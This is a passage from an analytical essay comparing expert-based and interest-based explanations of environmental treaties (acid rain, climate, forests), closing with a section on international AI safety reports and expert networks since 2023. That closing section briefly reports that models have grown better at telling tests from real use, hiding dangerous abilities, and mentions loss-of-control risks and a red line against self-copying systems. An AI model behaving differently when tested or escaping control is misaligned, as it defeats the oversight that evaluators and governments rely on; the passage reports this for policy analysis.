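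The 30% figure had no ecological basis. According to Sprinz, its supporters wanted a cut that was substantial but still low enough to attract many countries. *The International Acid Rain Problem from a Swedish Perspective* reports that sulphur and nitrogen deposition would have to fall by at least 90% to stop acidification. Sprinz calculated that if the signatories did exactly what they had promised and everyone else held emissions at the 1980 level, European emissions in 1993 would be only 18% lower. The uniform percentage also ignored where the sulphur fell. The second sulphur protocol, in 1994, considered this, and Patt notes in *Transboundary air pollution* that Germany promised a cut of 87% and Greece only 4%.

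### How the test worked

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured ecological vulnerability by how far acid deposition exceeded the critical load, the most an ecosystem can receive without significant harm. Critical loads vary with the local rock. Limestone neutralises acid, but the bedrock under much of Scandinavia cannot, so the same rain may leave one lake healthy and kill the fish in another.

The estimates of abatement costs came from cost curves that Markus Amann and Gabor Kornai drew up at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. A cost curve ranks a country's options for removing sulphur by cost per tonne, starting with the cheapest. Suppose a country has to remove 300,000 tonnes a year, and cleaner fuel can remove the first 200,000 at $300 a tonne, while equipment on power stations can remove the rest at $800 a tonne. The total is $140 million a year, or 0.14% of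 a national income of $100 billion.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta compared these two measures with the positions governments took in the negotiations and with whether they accepted the protocol. Sprinz's 1992 paper gives figures from the same sources for 24 countries. The table below divides those countries at the average for each measure. It illustrates the method and is not the classification Sprinz and Vaahtoranta published.

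| Type | Countries | Ratified by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Pusher | Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, France, Ireland, Netherlands, Switzerland, West Germany | 8 of 9 (all but Ireland) |
| Intermediate | East Germany, Poland | 0 of 2 |
| Bystander | Britain, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Soviet Union, Spain, Sweden | 6 of 9 (all but Britain, Portugal and Spain) |
| Dragger | Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Yugoslavia | 1 of 4 (Bulgaria) |

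Pushers ratified most often, as the theory predicts. But Norway, Sweden and Finland, which had campaigned for the treaty, are classified as bystanders. Lowering the dividing line from the average vulnerability score of 4.2 to 3.5 would make Norway and Sweden pushers, so their classification depends on the kind of arbitrary threshold that the authors warned about.

### Why only the pushers fitted

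In their 2002 review, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta concluded that the theory explained only the pushers well in this test. Most countries in the other three groups were passive about regulating sulphur. This is a failure of the theory, which predicts that draggers will be less willing to regulate than bystanders and intermediates. If all three groups behave alike, two types would describe the countries as well as four. Draggers may have been passive because the protocol did not penalise countries for staying out, so a reluctant government could ignore it rather than fight it.

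The pushers' success also proves little because, as with the Mediterranean protocol on pollution from land, the treaty was cheap to join. According to the cost curves, a 30% cut would cost Belgium and France roughly nothing, and five of the other pushers no more than 0.05% of national income. West Germany had already cut its emissions by more than 30% by 1986, before the protocol entered into force, because of laws it had passed for its own reasons.

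Compliance costs distinguished the countries that ratified the protocol from those that did not better than vulnerability did. In Sprinz's figures, compliance would have cost ratifiers an average of 0.20% of national income, compared with 1.05% for non-ratifiers. Yugoslavia's estimate of 4.36% inflates the second average, but the medians, 0.04% and 0.60%, are also far apart. Vulnerability scores averaged 4.65 for ratifiers and 3.54 for non-ratifiers, a gap that would appear by chance about one time in eleven if the groups did not differ.

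Imported pollution, which the four types leave out, was a better predictor of ratification than vulnerability. Countries that ratified received an average of 69% of their sulphur from abroad, compared with 47% for the others. This makes sense, because a country that produces most of its own acid rain can clean it up without a treaty, while a country like Norway needs other governments to act.

The vulnerability data date from 1991, six years after the protocol. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* calls this a second-best choice, since some countries had cut their emissions more than others in the meantime. It argues that those cuts had not yet improved ecosystems much, so governments' incentives were still about the same. It adds that sorting countries only into high and low vulnerability makes small errors matter less.

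That defence is fairly convincing for countries like Austria and Norway, where domestic cuts could do little to change how much sulphur fell on their land. It is weaker for countries near the dividing line, because European sulphur emissions fell by 25–30% during the 1980s. Any error probably biases the test against the theory, since countries that cut early would look less vulnerable in 1991 than they had been in 1985. More seriously, no government had these maps when it chose its position. The ozone test avoided this problem by using cancer rates from a decade before the treaty.

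West Germany shows how much a government's perception of damage can matter. Its forests were already at risk in 1979, when it opposed firm limits. In late 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a series on dying forests, and in June 1982 the government announced a strict programme of domestic controls. A government report that autumn found damage on 7.7% of the forest area. Sprinz and Wahl, in *Reversing Course*, put the cost of a 30% cut at about 1.4 billion marks a year, or 0.05% of national income, while estimates of damage to buildings and other materials alone came to 3–4 billion. They describe the country as a dragger that became a pusher, although under the model, costs that low would have made it a bystander before 1982. Scientists never showed that air pollution was the main cause of the forest damage, and the fear of "forest death" turned out to be greatly exaggerated. As with the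 Mediterranean report on land-based pollution, an alarming finding changed policy even though it was not sound. Sprinz and Wahl also give great weight to the Green Party, which was taking votes from the established parties, so experts and damage estimates were not the only causes of the change in policy.

### Britain's refusal

Cost does not explain why Britain stayed out. Britain's estimated cost was 0.04% of national income, the same as for Austria, Denmark and Switzerland, which all ratified. Britain was also planning a cut as large as the protocol required. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, reports a junior environment minister saying on 4 July that the government aimed to reduce emissions by 30% from the 1980 level by the end of the 1990s, whereas the protocol's deadline was 1993.

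The government also objected to the 1980 base year because it would get no credit for earlier reductions. The minister said the planned cut would leave emissions 47% below their 1970 peak, which implies that they had already fallen by about 24% during the 1970s. The complaint was reasonable, but it doesn't show that Britain couldn't afford the remaining cut. By May 1984, emissions were 34% below the 1970 level (Hansard, 1984). That was about 13% below the 1980 level on these figures, so Britain was more than a third of the way to the target.

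Exported pollution is a better explanation. Britain was the largest emitter of sulphur in Western Europe, and only Greece and Spain had lower vulnerability scores. Since 85% of the sulphur falling on Britain was its own, other countries' cuts would do little for it, while part of the benefit of British cuts would go to Scandinavia. The interest-based explanation therefore predicts reluctance but not outright refusal, because Italy ratified with almost the same vulnerability score and similarly low costs. However, Italy received more of its sulphur from outside, about 41%.

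Haas's theory suggests looking at which experts ministers heard. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned utility that ran the power stations, was both a major polluter and a source of scientific advice. A programme by the Cabinet Office's chief scientific adviser (Nicholson 1984) lists the speakers for a presentation on acid rain. The director of the utility's laboratories was to cover ways of cleaning up power stations, and the environment department's chief scientist forests. The utility and the National Coal Board also paid for a five-year study under the Royal Society. The government cited this study when it argued that it needed to understand the science better before acting. If industry's experts had as much standing as environmental scientists, and the two groups disagreed, Haas would expect ministers to decide on political grounds.

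The environment department was nevertheless willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2014), a list of her office's files, includes a minute on acid rain from the environment secretary, dated 24 June 1985. Four days later, her policy advisers sent her a minute on the 30% Club. The support of environmental officials was not enough, as in the American dispute over ozone in 1987.

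President Reagan, unlike Thatcher, sided with those officials. But the ozone treaty was expected to bring very large benefits to Americans, whereas much of the benefit from a British sulphur cut would have gone to foreigners. This difference favours the interest-based explanation, though the science may also have mattered, since British officials still doubted that cutting emissions would restore Scandinavian lakes.

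Under the same prime minister, Britain accepted a 1988 protocol that froze nitrogen oxide emissions. Sprinz reports that British officials thought their country was more vulnerable to nitrogen oxides than to sulphur and expected nitrogen oxides to cost much less to control. The comparison isn't perfect, because a freeze is also easier to accept than a 30% cut, but Britain's position changed in the direction that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would predict.

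### Levy on public pressure

In *European acid rain*, Levy (1993) adds a cause that neither account includes. He argues that publicly listing which governments had and had not made commitments put pressure on the laggards. He calls this "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display betting at racecourses. The 30% Club worked this way because anyone could see who had joined.

In the earlier notation, this pressure adds a term P to the benefits, so a government signs if q × D + P > C. P is the value, as a share of national income, that the government places on not being seen as a laggard. A researcher would have to measure P independently, perhaps from press coverage or diplomatic protests, because otherwise P could be used to explain any signature after the fact.

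Britain faced such pressure. Members of Parliament repeatedly asked why it had not joined the club, and Hansard (1985) records one of them asking Thatcher a few days after the Helsinki meeting. That October, a newsletter from the acid rain campaign group AirClim (1985) carried an item headed "Tourist boycott of Britain". According to the Press and Journal, Scandinavians came to know the country in the 1980s as the "dirty man of Europe". Since C was only 0.04%, even a small P might have been enough to make Britain join, but Thatcher still refused.

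Pressure may have had more effect on what Britain did at home. In 1986 the government authorised the utility to fit sulphur-removing equipment to 6,000 megawatts of existing power stations, which was expected to cost about £600 million and cut national emissions by 14%. But the European Community was also trying to limit emissions from large power stations, so it is hard to tell how much the 30% Club influenced the decision.

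Levy's argument could also help explain signatures in Eastern Europe that made little sense on cost. Bulgaria ratified even though compliance would have cost an estimated 1.81% of its national income. East Germany signed but never ratified, and Czechoslovakia ratified but did not at first pass the laws it needed to comply. Another possible reason is that the Soviet Union wanted good relations with Western governments during a dispute over nuclear missiles, and its allies may have followed its lead. Under either explanation, a government could sign without cutting its emissions. Sprinz says that Polish officials refused to sign because they knew their country could not afford to comply. Poland was therefore counted among the laggards, while East Germany was counted among the signatories even though it did not carry out the treaty either.

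## Climate change and deforestation: strong science with weak or no treaties

Both explanations are based on treaties that governments concluded. Haas studied the Mediterranean and the ozone layer, while Sprinz and Vaahtoranta studied ozone and sulphur. A theory based on successes can mistake a common feature for a cause. Well-placed scientists may have contributed to every treaty in the sample, but they may have been just as active in negotiations that failed. Climate change and deforestation provide some of the missing cases. Governments have had organised scientific advice on both for decades, yet the main climate treaty lets each country choose its own target, and no global treaty protects forests.

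### Firmer evidence and looser targets

UNEP and the WMO set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review published climate research. Governments nominate its scientists, and government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. The panel's findings have become much firmer. Haas, in *Environment*, quotes its 1996 conclusion that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2021 the panel called that influence unequivocal.

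The treaties did not become stricter to match the science. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2016) remark in *Predicting Paris* that the UN climate convention of 1992 has universal support, perhaps because it is mostly declaratory. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2012, and required no cuts from developing countries. According to Grundmann, scientists working with the IPCC thought that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60% to stabilise the climate.

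According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*, 195 nations adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus in 2015, with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Each country must have a target, report on it and regularly replace it with a stronger one, but has no legal duty to reach it. Between Kyoto and Paris, the evidence grew stronger and binding national targets disappeared. A rise in q, the probability governments assign to the harm, cannot explain that change. A better explanation is that Paris had to include countries that would have refused binding cuts, among them China and the United States.

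The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Sprinz and colleagues attribute this to fear of the effect on the American economy and to the lack of obligations for emerging economies. The economic fear concerns C, the cost of the cuts. The lack of obligations concerns D, the damage the treaty would spare the country, because American cuts would prevent less warming if emissions kept growing elsewhere.

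### Do damage and cost predict climate positions?

Ian Rowlands applied the interest-based explanation to climate policy in a 1995 study of 24 countries. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe his method. He measured vulnerability by the expected effects of rising seas and changes in agriculture. He took abatement costs from three existing studies and estimated them for the missing countries from their projected energy needs and their scope for switching fuels. He also allowed for side benefits of cutting emissions. He then predicted whether each country would promote an agreement, resist it or stay passive.

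Eleven of the 24 countries behaved as Rowlands predicted, which is a weak result. Assigning the three responses at random would get eight right on average, and eleven or more right about one time in seven. Rowlands concluded only that the approach may be helpful, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta agreed with him that it might need a fuller model of domestic politics.

They found more support in a 1997 study by Kawashima, who interviewed experts in five industrialised countries. She classed Germany and the Netherlands as leaders, Britain and Japan as followers and the United States as a laggard. Interviewees in every country except the United States expressed concern about the ecological effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the cost of cutting carbon dioxide. But interviewees in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan also said that political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of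 the scientific evidence or the expense. Pressure from the rest of the European Union influenced Britain, and Japan wanted an active international role. Damage and cost were therefore two influences among several, even though the study relied on interviewees' own accounts, which tilted it towards respectable motives.

The talks on implementing the Kyoto Protocol are better evidence for the interest-based explanation. Grundmann reports that at The Hague in 2000, the American and European delegations largely agreed that people were warming the planet and that governments should respond. They disagreed about how far a country could meet its target through carbon trading and reforestation, which would have made compliance cheaper for the United States, whose emissions per person were almost five times the world average. Britain and Germany had cut carbon dioxide significantly, but largely because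 Britain had closed coal mines and East German industry had collapsed after 1990. Kyoto's 1990 base year gave them credit for those reductions. Britain had refused the sulphur protocol partly because that protocol's base year gave no such credit.

Cross-country studies disagree about whether a country's vulnerability to climate change affects its climate policy. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer, in a 2009 article on democracy and climate policy, found that the expected impact of climate change on a country had little effect on its political commitment to reducing emissions. Tubi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012 and thought that a country's institutions were a better guide. Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, found that vulnerability, power and democracy were among the best predictors of what governments asked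 for before the 2009 Copenhagen conference.

These findings are compatible because one concerns negotiating positions and the other domestic policy. Bangladesh can do very little about rising seas by cutting its own small emissions, so its vulnerability gives it more reason to demand cuts from other countries than to make its own. The effect of vulnerability should therefore appear in negotiations before it appears in domestic policy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta set out to explain negotiating positions, so the Copenhagen study is closer to their question.

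Bailer and Weiler used 43 official documents, with more than 1,600 pages of proposed legal text, to record each government's position on how much developed countries should cut their emissions by 2020 and how firmly they should be required to pay for cuts elsewhere. Interviews with delegates from 56 countries gave similar answers, especially on emissions, where the correlation with the documents was 0.92. On average, developed countries wanted to cut their emissions by 31.1%, while developing countries wanted them to cut by 42.2%. Interests easily explain this gap, since developing countries were asking for a benefit that developed countries would pay for.

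However, the study did not test whether vulnerable countries wanted stricter rules. It measured how cooperative a country was by how close its position was to the median, because the median is a plausible guess at where governments might agree. The median position was a 42.5% cut. Bolivia, which asked for 49%, would therefore count as no more cooperative than a country that offered 36%, since both are 6.5 points from the median. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would call Bolivia a likely pusher and expect the other country to be more reluctant, so the finding that vulnerability matters only partly supports them.

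The results for democracies suggest that it matters who pays at home. Bailer and Weiler found that democracies did not commit to substantial emission cuts, which they attribute to pressure from domestic industry, but were more willing than other states to finance cuts abroad. A tax-funded payment spreads the cost across all taxpayers, while an emission limit concentrates it on firms that can organise against the limit. Abatement cost as a share of national income does not capture this difference, as was also the case for the European CFC producers. Membership of many international organisations did not seem to make governments more cooperative.

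For the Paris Agreement, the most direct test is an undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster 2018). It sorted countries into the four types and compared the position each type predicts with the country's observed position. The predictions were exactly right for about a third of the positions and at least roughly right for about two thirds. Random guesses among four positions would be exactly right a quarter of the time. If "roughly right" means within one step on a four-step scale, random guesses would be roughly right 62.5% of the time (10 of the 16 possible combinations). On that reading, the theory did only slightly better than chance.

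Poor measurement may be part of the reason. Schuster cites Bättig and Bernauer's remark that scholars do not agree on how to estimate the cost of reducing emissions. This is a serious problem for a theory in which abatement cost is one of two variables. But governments face the same difficulty, so it is unclear what cost they would have had in mind when they chose their positions.

### Forecasting the Paris Agreement

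Sprinz and colleagues published forecasts of the Paris outcome in October and November 2015, before the conference opened, so they could not adjust their theory to fit the result. They identified 13 disputed issues, such as who should pay for climate finance and whether there would be a goal for 2050, and scored the possible outcomes of each from 0 to 100. On the 2050 goal, 0 meant no goal and 100 meant zero net emissions.

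For their simplest method, the researchers invited 104 experts to predict the outcome on each scale, and 38 did so, about a quarter of them negotiators. The other two methods were computer models of bargaining among 16 countries and groups of countries. The researchers estimated the position of each country or group from 185 documents and interviews, and scored its influence and how important each issue was to it.

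One of these, the Exchange Model, starts from a weighted average of positions:

expected outcome = sum of (influence × importance × position) ÷ sum of (influence × importance).

Suppose a small state wants 100, has an influence of 0.2 and gives the issue an importance of 1, so its weight is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A large state wants 20, has an influence of 0.8 and gives the issue an importance of 0.5, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The expected outcome is (0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) ÷ 0.6, or about 47. States in the model can then trade, each giving way on an issue it cares less about in return for support on another. In the inclusive version they can trade across all 13 issues, and in the restrictive version only within groups of related issues.

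The other model, the Predictioneer's Game, treats each issue separately. States make proposals to one another in pairs. Neither state knows whether the other would rather negotiate or use pressure, and each revises its guesses as the game goes on.

After the conference, the researchers compared the forecasts with the text. The table gives the average error across the 13 issues. The row for a constant guess of 50 is a calculation from their published scores and was not part of their study.

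| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts' forecasts | 14.9 |
| Exchange Model, restrictive version | 18.6 |
| A guess of 50 on every issue | 18.8 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 |
| Individual experts, on average | 20.8 |
| Exchange Model, inclusive version | 24.4 |

The experts did best when the researchers averaged their answers, because optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, even for the weaker inclusive version. Guessing the middle of every scale would have done about as well as either model. This is disappointing for an approach whose advocates report success rates above 90% for the Predictioneer's Game and its predecessors. The models had a better record on Copenhagen, where 2009 forecasts from the Exchange Model correctly identified two issues that would block a comprehensive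 agreement.

The experts' predictions were most accurate on finance. Climate Home News reported before the conference that 68% of them expected an unspecified increase above $100 billion a year, and 66% expected that developed countries would have to contribute while others could choose to. The researchers judged that governments agreed on exactly that. The models had predicted more generous finance, with scores of 41 to 60, while the actual outcome scored 20.

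Governments accepted stronger duties to report their emissions, and a firmer rule that each new target must improve on the last, than any of the experts or models had forecast. These procedural duties cost much less than cutting emissions, so accepting them is consistent with an explanation based on state interests, but nobody using such an explanation predicted it.

The outcome scores are uncertain. Sprinz and colleagues first asked 12 outside experts to score the Paris Agreement. Six did, and their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues, so the researchers scored the text themselves. One negotiator told them that delegates at the next conference, in Bonn, spent much of their time working out what governments had decided in Paris.

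The exercise also tests something narrower than the interest-based explanation, because both models take governments' positions as given and predict the outcome of negotiations, while Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory tries to explain where those positions come from. Testing that theory in the same way would require predicting each country's position from its vulnerability and costs before its government announced it. The exercise didn't test Haas's theory either, because the researchers left scientists out of the models after negotiators and observers told them that the conferences were mainly a matter between governments.

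### Why the IPCC had less influence than the ozone scientists

Haas can explain why climate treaties are weak by pointing to what leaders knew about the opposition they would face. Haas writes that when Mediterranean politicians followed scientists' advice in the 1970s, they did not know who would oppose controls, and took political gambles they would probably have avoided if they had foreseen the resistance from industry. On climate change, leaders came to see what a serious limit on carbon dioxide would mean for oil and coal companies, car makers and electricity users, and those groups could see it too.

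Haas's other reason is that he considers the IPCC too closely tied to the governments it advises. In a 2004 article, *When Does Power Listen to Truth?*, he argues that scientists have more influence when they reach agreement with some independence from governments. Ministries choose who takes part in the IPCC and negotiate the wording of its summary, so its members cannot easily form a community with a policy aim of their own.

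The argument about known costs makes Haas's theory more precise, since it predicts that experts will have the most influence early, before the people who would lose from a policy realise it. But accepting it also means accepting much of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's interest-based explanation. If ministers follow experts only until they learn what the advice will cost, interests decide every question on which the costs are large and familiar. Haas comes close to saying so when he writes that people who must pay for pollution control are usually better organised than those who benefit.

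The ozone treaty suggests that the size of the cost matters more than whether leaders know it. In 1987, American officials had estimates of the cost of giving up CFCs, and they still backed the treaty because the same estimates showed far larger benefits. Knowledge of the costs weakened the experts' position on climate change because those costs were high, which fits the interest-based explanation.

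The argument about independence is more distinctive but harder to support. The IPCC reached strong conclusions under government control, with Americans and Saudis among the delegates who approved its summaries. Government agencies such as NASA also helped produce the ozone assessments. Governments have the most reason to control an assessment when its results could be expensive, as when France blocked research on Mediterranean pollution. Close control may therefore result from the interests at stake rather than being a separate cause of weak treaties. Testing this would require comparing assessments that differ in independence but address equally costly problems.

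Grundmann blames the search for consensus. In his view, the IPCC's founders learned the wrong lesson from ozone, where scientists such as Rowland had campaigned and American diplomats had used the press to pressure Europe. Nobody mounted a comparable campaign on climate change. He suggests Europeans may have trusted the IPCC to persuade everyone, and so made little effort to influence American opinion.

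His press counts only partly support his argument. Around four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published 158 reports mentioning the greenhouse effect and the *New York Times* published 83, which fits Germany's greater support for controls. But around the Kyoto conference, the figures were 50 and 53. The United States rejected the protocol even though its leading newspaper had covered the issue about as much as Germany's. A few months before the conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy.

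### Canada and the United States change course

Withdrawals from climate agreements test the predictions about reversal. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, just before the end of the first compliance period. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level, partly because of oil production. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would cost about C$14 billion, or roughly 0.8% of national income. The science had become stronger since Canada ratified the protocol, but the cost of complying had become larger and more immediate. The interest-based explanation predicts withdrawal in those circumstances. The case isn't perfect, because the same government had restricted federal scientists' contact with the press, which suggests that experts had also lost standing.

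The American withdrawals fit both theories less well. On 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement for a second time. In January 2026 he announced that the country would leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention, both of which it had stayed in throughout his first term.

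The evidence remained strong. The year 2024 was the hottest on record, and in September 2025 the US National Academies concluded that the harm greenhouse gases do to Americans was beyond scientific dispute. The country was also no less exposed than before. NOAA counted 27 American weather disasters in 2024 that each cost at least $1 billion, although climate change did not cause all of them.

The costs of cutting emissions had mostly fallen since the United States first joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, because solar panels and batteries had become much cheaper. The country was the world's largest producer of oil and gas, which gave part of its economy a reason to oppose limits, but that had also been true under President Biden. The agreement did not oblige the country to meet its target. The clearest saving from leaving was in aid to poorer countries, but a president could have stopped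 those payments without leaving. The Biden administration put that aid at about $11 billion in 2024, or 0.04% of national income.

Experts did lose access to the government, but mostly after the first decision. In February 2025 the administration kept American officials from attending an IPCC meeting in China. In April it dismissed the nearly 400 people writing the next national climate assessment, and that summer the Energy Department published a review by five researchers known for doubting mainstream estimates of the danger of climate change. In February 2026 the EPA, where part of Haas's ozone community had worked, revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

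Haas expects support for a treaty to weaken after a government removes its experts. The 2026 withdrawal from the climate convention and the IPCC did follow the dismissal of experts, but the order to leave the Paris Agreement came before it. The 2024 election more likely caused both the dismissals and the withdrawals. The dismissals also show that institutional posts offer experts little protection against a president who does not want their advice. Haas thought it would take a certain kind of crisis to dislodge established experts, and no such crisis had occurred.

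A defender of the interest-based explanation could say that the new administration put q or D much lower than the old one had. Good evidence for this predates the decision: Trump had publicly dismissed global warming as a hoax years earlier and had already left the Paris Agreement once. But then the inequality describes a president's beliefs, which the country's measured vulnerability and costs do not predict. Both theories would have to include which party governs.

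This is an old pattern in American climate policy. In 2002, Grundmann contrasted the objections in principle of both Presidents Bush with President Clinton's acceptance of a treaty that did not cost too much. American abatement costs did not rise and fall with those changes of president. High costs may explain why a large constituency always opposes climate treaties, while elections determine whether it controls the government's position.

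### Forests, reefs and harm across borders

Governments tried to negotiate a forest convention before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Malaysia and India resisted, insisting that forests belong to the countries where they grow, and the summit produced only a non-legally binding statement of principles. More than a decade of UN talks then led to another voluntary instrument in 2007. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had been publishing surveys of the world's forests since the 1940s, so a lack of data was not an obvious obstacle.

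Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist, set out to explain such failures in *Science and International Environmental Policy* (2006). He compared deforestation and the decline of coral reefs, which have no binding global treaties, with ozone depletion and acid rain, which do have treaties. Earlier studies had usually asked whether governments had enough scientific knowledge. Dimitrov divided that knowledge into three kinds:

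1. the extent of the problem, such as how much forest a country is losing;
2. its causes, such as logging or clearance for farms;
3. its consequences across borders, such as what the loss of that forest does to people in other countries.

He concluded that only reliable knowledge of cross-border consequences was critical to getting a treaty. Governments knew fairly well how much forest was disappearing and why, but not how much its loss harmed other countries. The best-documented effects, such as soil erosion and the loss of timber and firewood, were local. Much of the harm from a dying reef also falls on nearby fisheries, beaches and tourist businesses. Governments responded to reef decline with voluntary cooperation, mainly through the International Coral Reef Initiative, which began in 1994.

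The gaps in knowledge about ozone were almost the opposite. In 1987 scientists had not yet settled the extent of ozone loss or the cause of the Antarctic hole, but they knew that CFCs released anywhere could expose people in every country to more ultraviolet radiation. On acid rain, scientists could use European monitoring stations and computer models to estimate how much of Norway's sulphur came from abroad, even while the extent and cause of the damage to German forests were still disputed.

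The distinction connects expert knowledge with state interests. Suppose Japan is deciding whether to support a treaty that would save forests in Brazil. Japan can't work out D from a survey showing that Brazil has lost 10% of its forest, because it also needs to know how the loss affects Japan. Without that knowledge, Japan has no reason to pay for a treaty, and Brazil has no reason to accept foreign limits on its own land. In Dimitrov's account, experts matter because they let governments calculate their interests, which leaves less room for Haas's claim that experts can give governments new goals.

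But four cases cannot rule out other explanations. The two problems that led to treaties also had fairly cheap remedies, whereas protecting forests would require particular countries to give up farmland, timber and mining on a large scale. Low vulnerability to the cross-border effects and high abatement costs would make those countries draggers even if everyone fully understood the consequences. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, likewise gives national interests and sovereignty as much weight as knowledge in all three of his cases, ozone, climate and forestry.

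Climate change is a hard case for Dimitrov's argument. Scientists know that a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is released, and they have described the consequences in great detail. Governments negotiated treaties, as he would expect, but the treaties are weak. Knowledge of cross-border harm may therefore be necessary for a treaty but not enough to make governments accept expensive duties.

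Later research on forests supports that reading. Scientists can now say much more about how clearing the Amazon affects other countries, and they attribute roughly a tenth of human carbon dioxide emissions to deforestation and other changes in land use. In response, more than 140 countries pledged at Glasgow in 2021 to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030, but the pledge is not binding. In November 2025 Brazil launched a fund that would pay tropical countries for each hectare of forest they keep, a side payment of the kind Sprinz and Vaahtoranta recommend. Brazil wanted the fund to reach $125 billion, but the first pledges came to less than $10 billion.

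## AI expert assessments since 2023 and how governments responded

Governments have commissioned expert reviews of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, only since 2023. Many of the dangers these reviews cover have not happened yet. According to Haas's theory, experts should have influence here, because the subject is technical, most ministers know little about it and the uncertainty is great. But industry also has a lot at stake, and experts in the ozone and climate cases had less influence where that was true.

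### Who advises governments

The longest-running review is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, appeared in 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, so the team added two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

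The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, published in February, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. It describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas.

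The writers decide what goes into the report. Nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advise them, but governments do not approve the text line by line as they do for the IPCC's summaries. China, India and Saudi Arabia nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first edition but is not listed for 2026.

The UN General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states could discuss the panel's findings, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating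 experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They are not allowed to study military uses of AI. Their first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also stresses how concentrated the technology is, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

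The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, with no government mandate. They began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. In their first statement, participants asked governments to register the most capable models and asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. In statements from Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems are safe.

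Many of the same people take part in the safety report, the UN panel and the Dialogues. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and helped to convene the Dialogues. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel. Other senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have signed statements from the Dialogues. This network is more international than the one Haas described for ozone, most of whose members worked in the United States. Because of the overlap, agreement between the bodies only weakly confirms their findings. For example, the UN panel cites the safety report for one of its central points, that governments must either act on thin evidence or risk acting too late.

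### The network and Haas's definition

Haas's first requirement is shared values. The scientists in this network agree that humans should keep control of AI and that nobody should build systems likely to cause mass deaths. They differ over how much attention catastrophic risks deserve compared with other harms. The Dialogues are almost entirely about catastrophes, while the UN panel also covers child safety, human rights and the thousands of languages that current models serve badly.

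In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the panel still gives more space to catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, although they do not question those members' integrity. Signatories of the Dialogues' statements probably share the values Haas requires, but AI researchers as a whole do not seem to.

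Common causal beliefs are the second requirement. Experts broadly agree that AI can help people commit fraud or find weaknesses in software, because both have already happened. They agree much less about extreme risks. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* reported that contributors to the 2024 interim report disagreed about the likelihood of large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism. The 2026 edition still records a split among economists. Some expect new jobs to replace those lost, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages.

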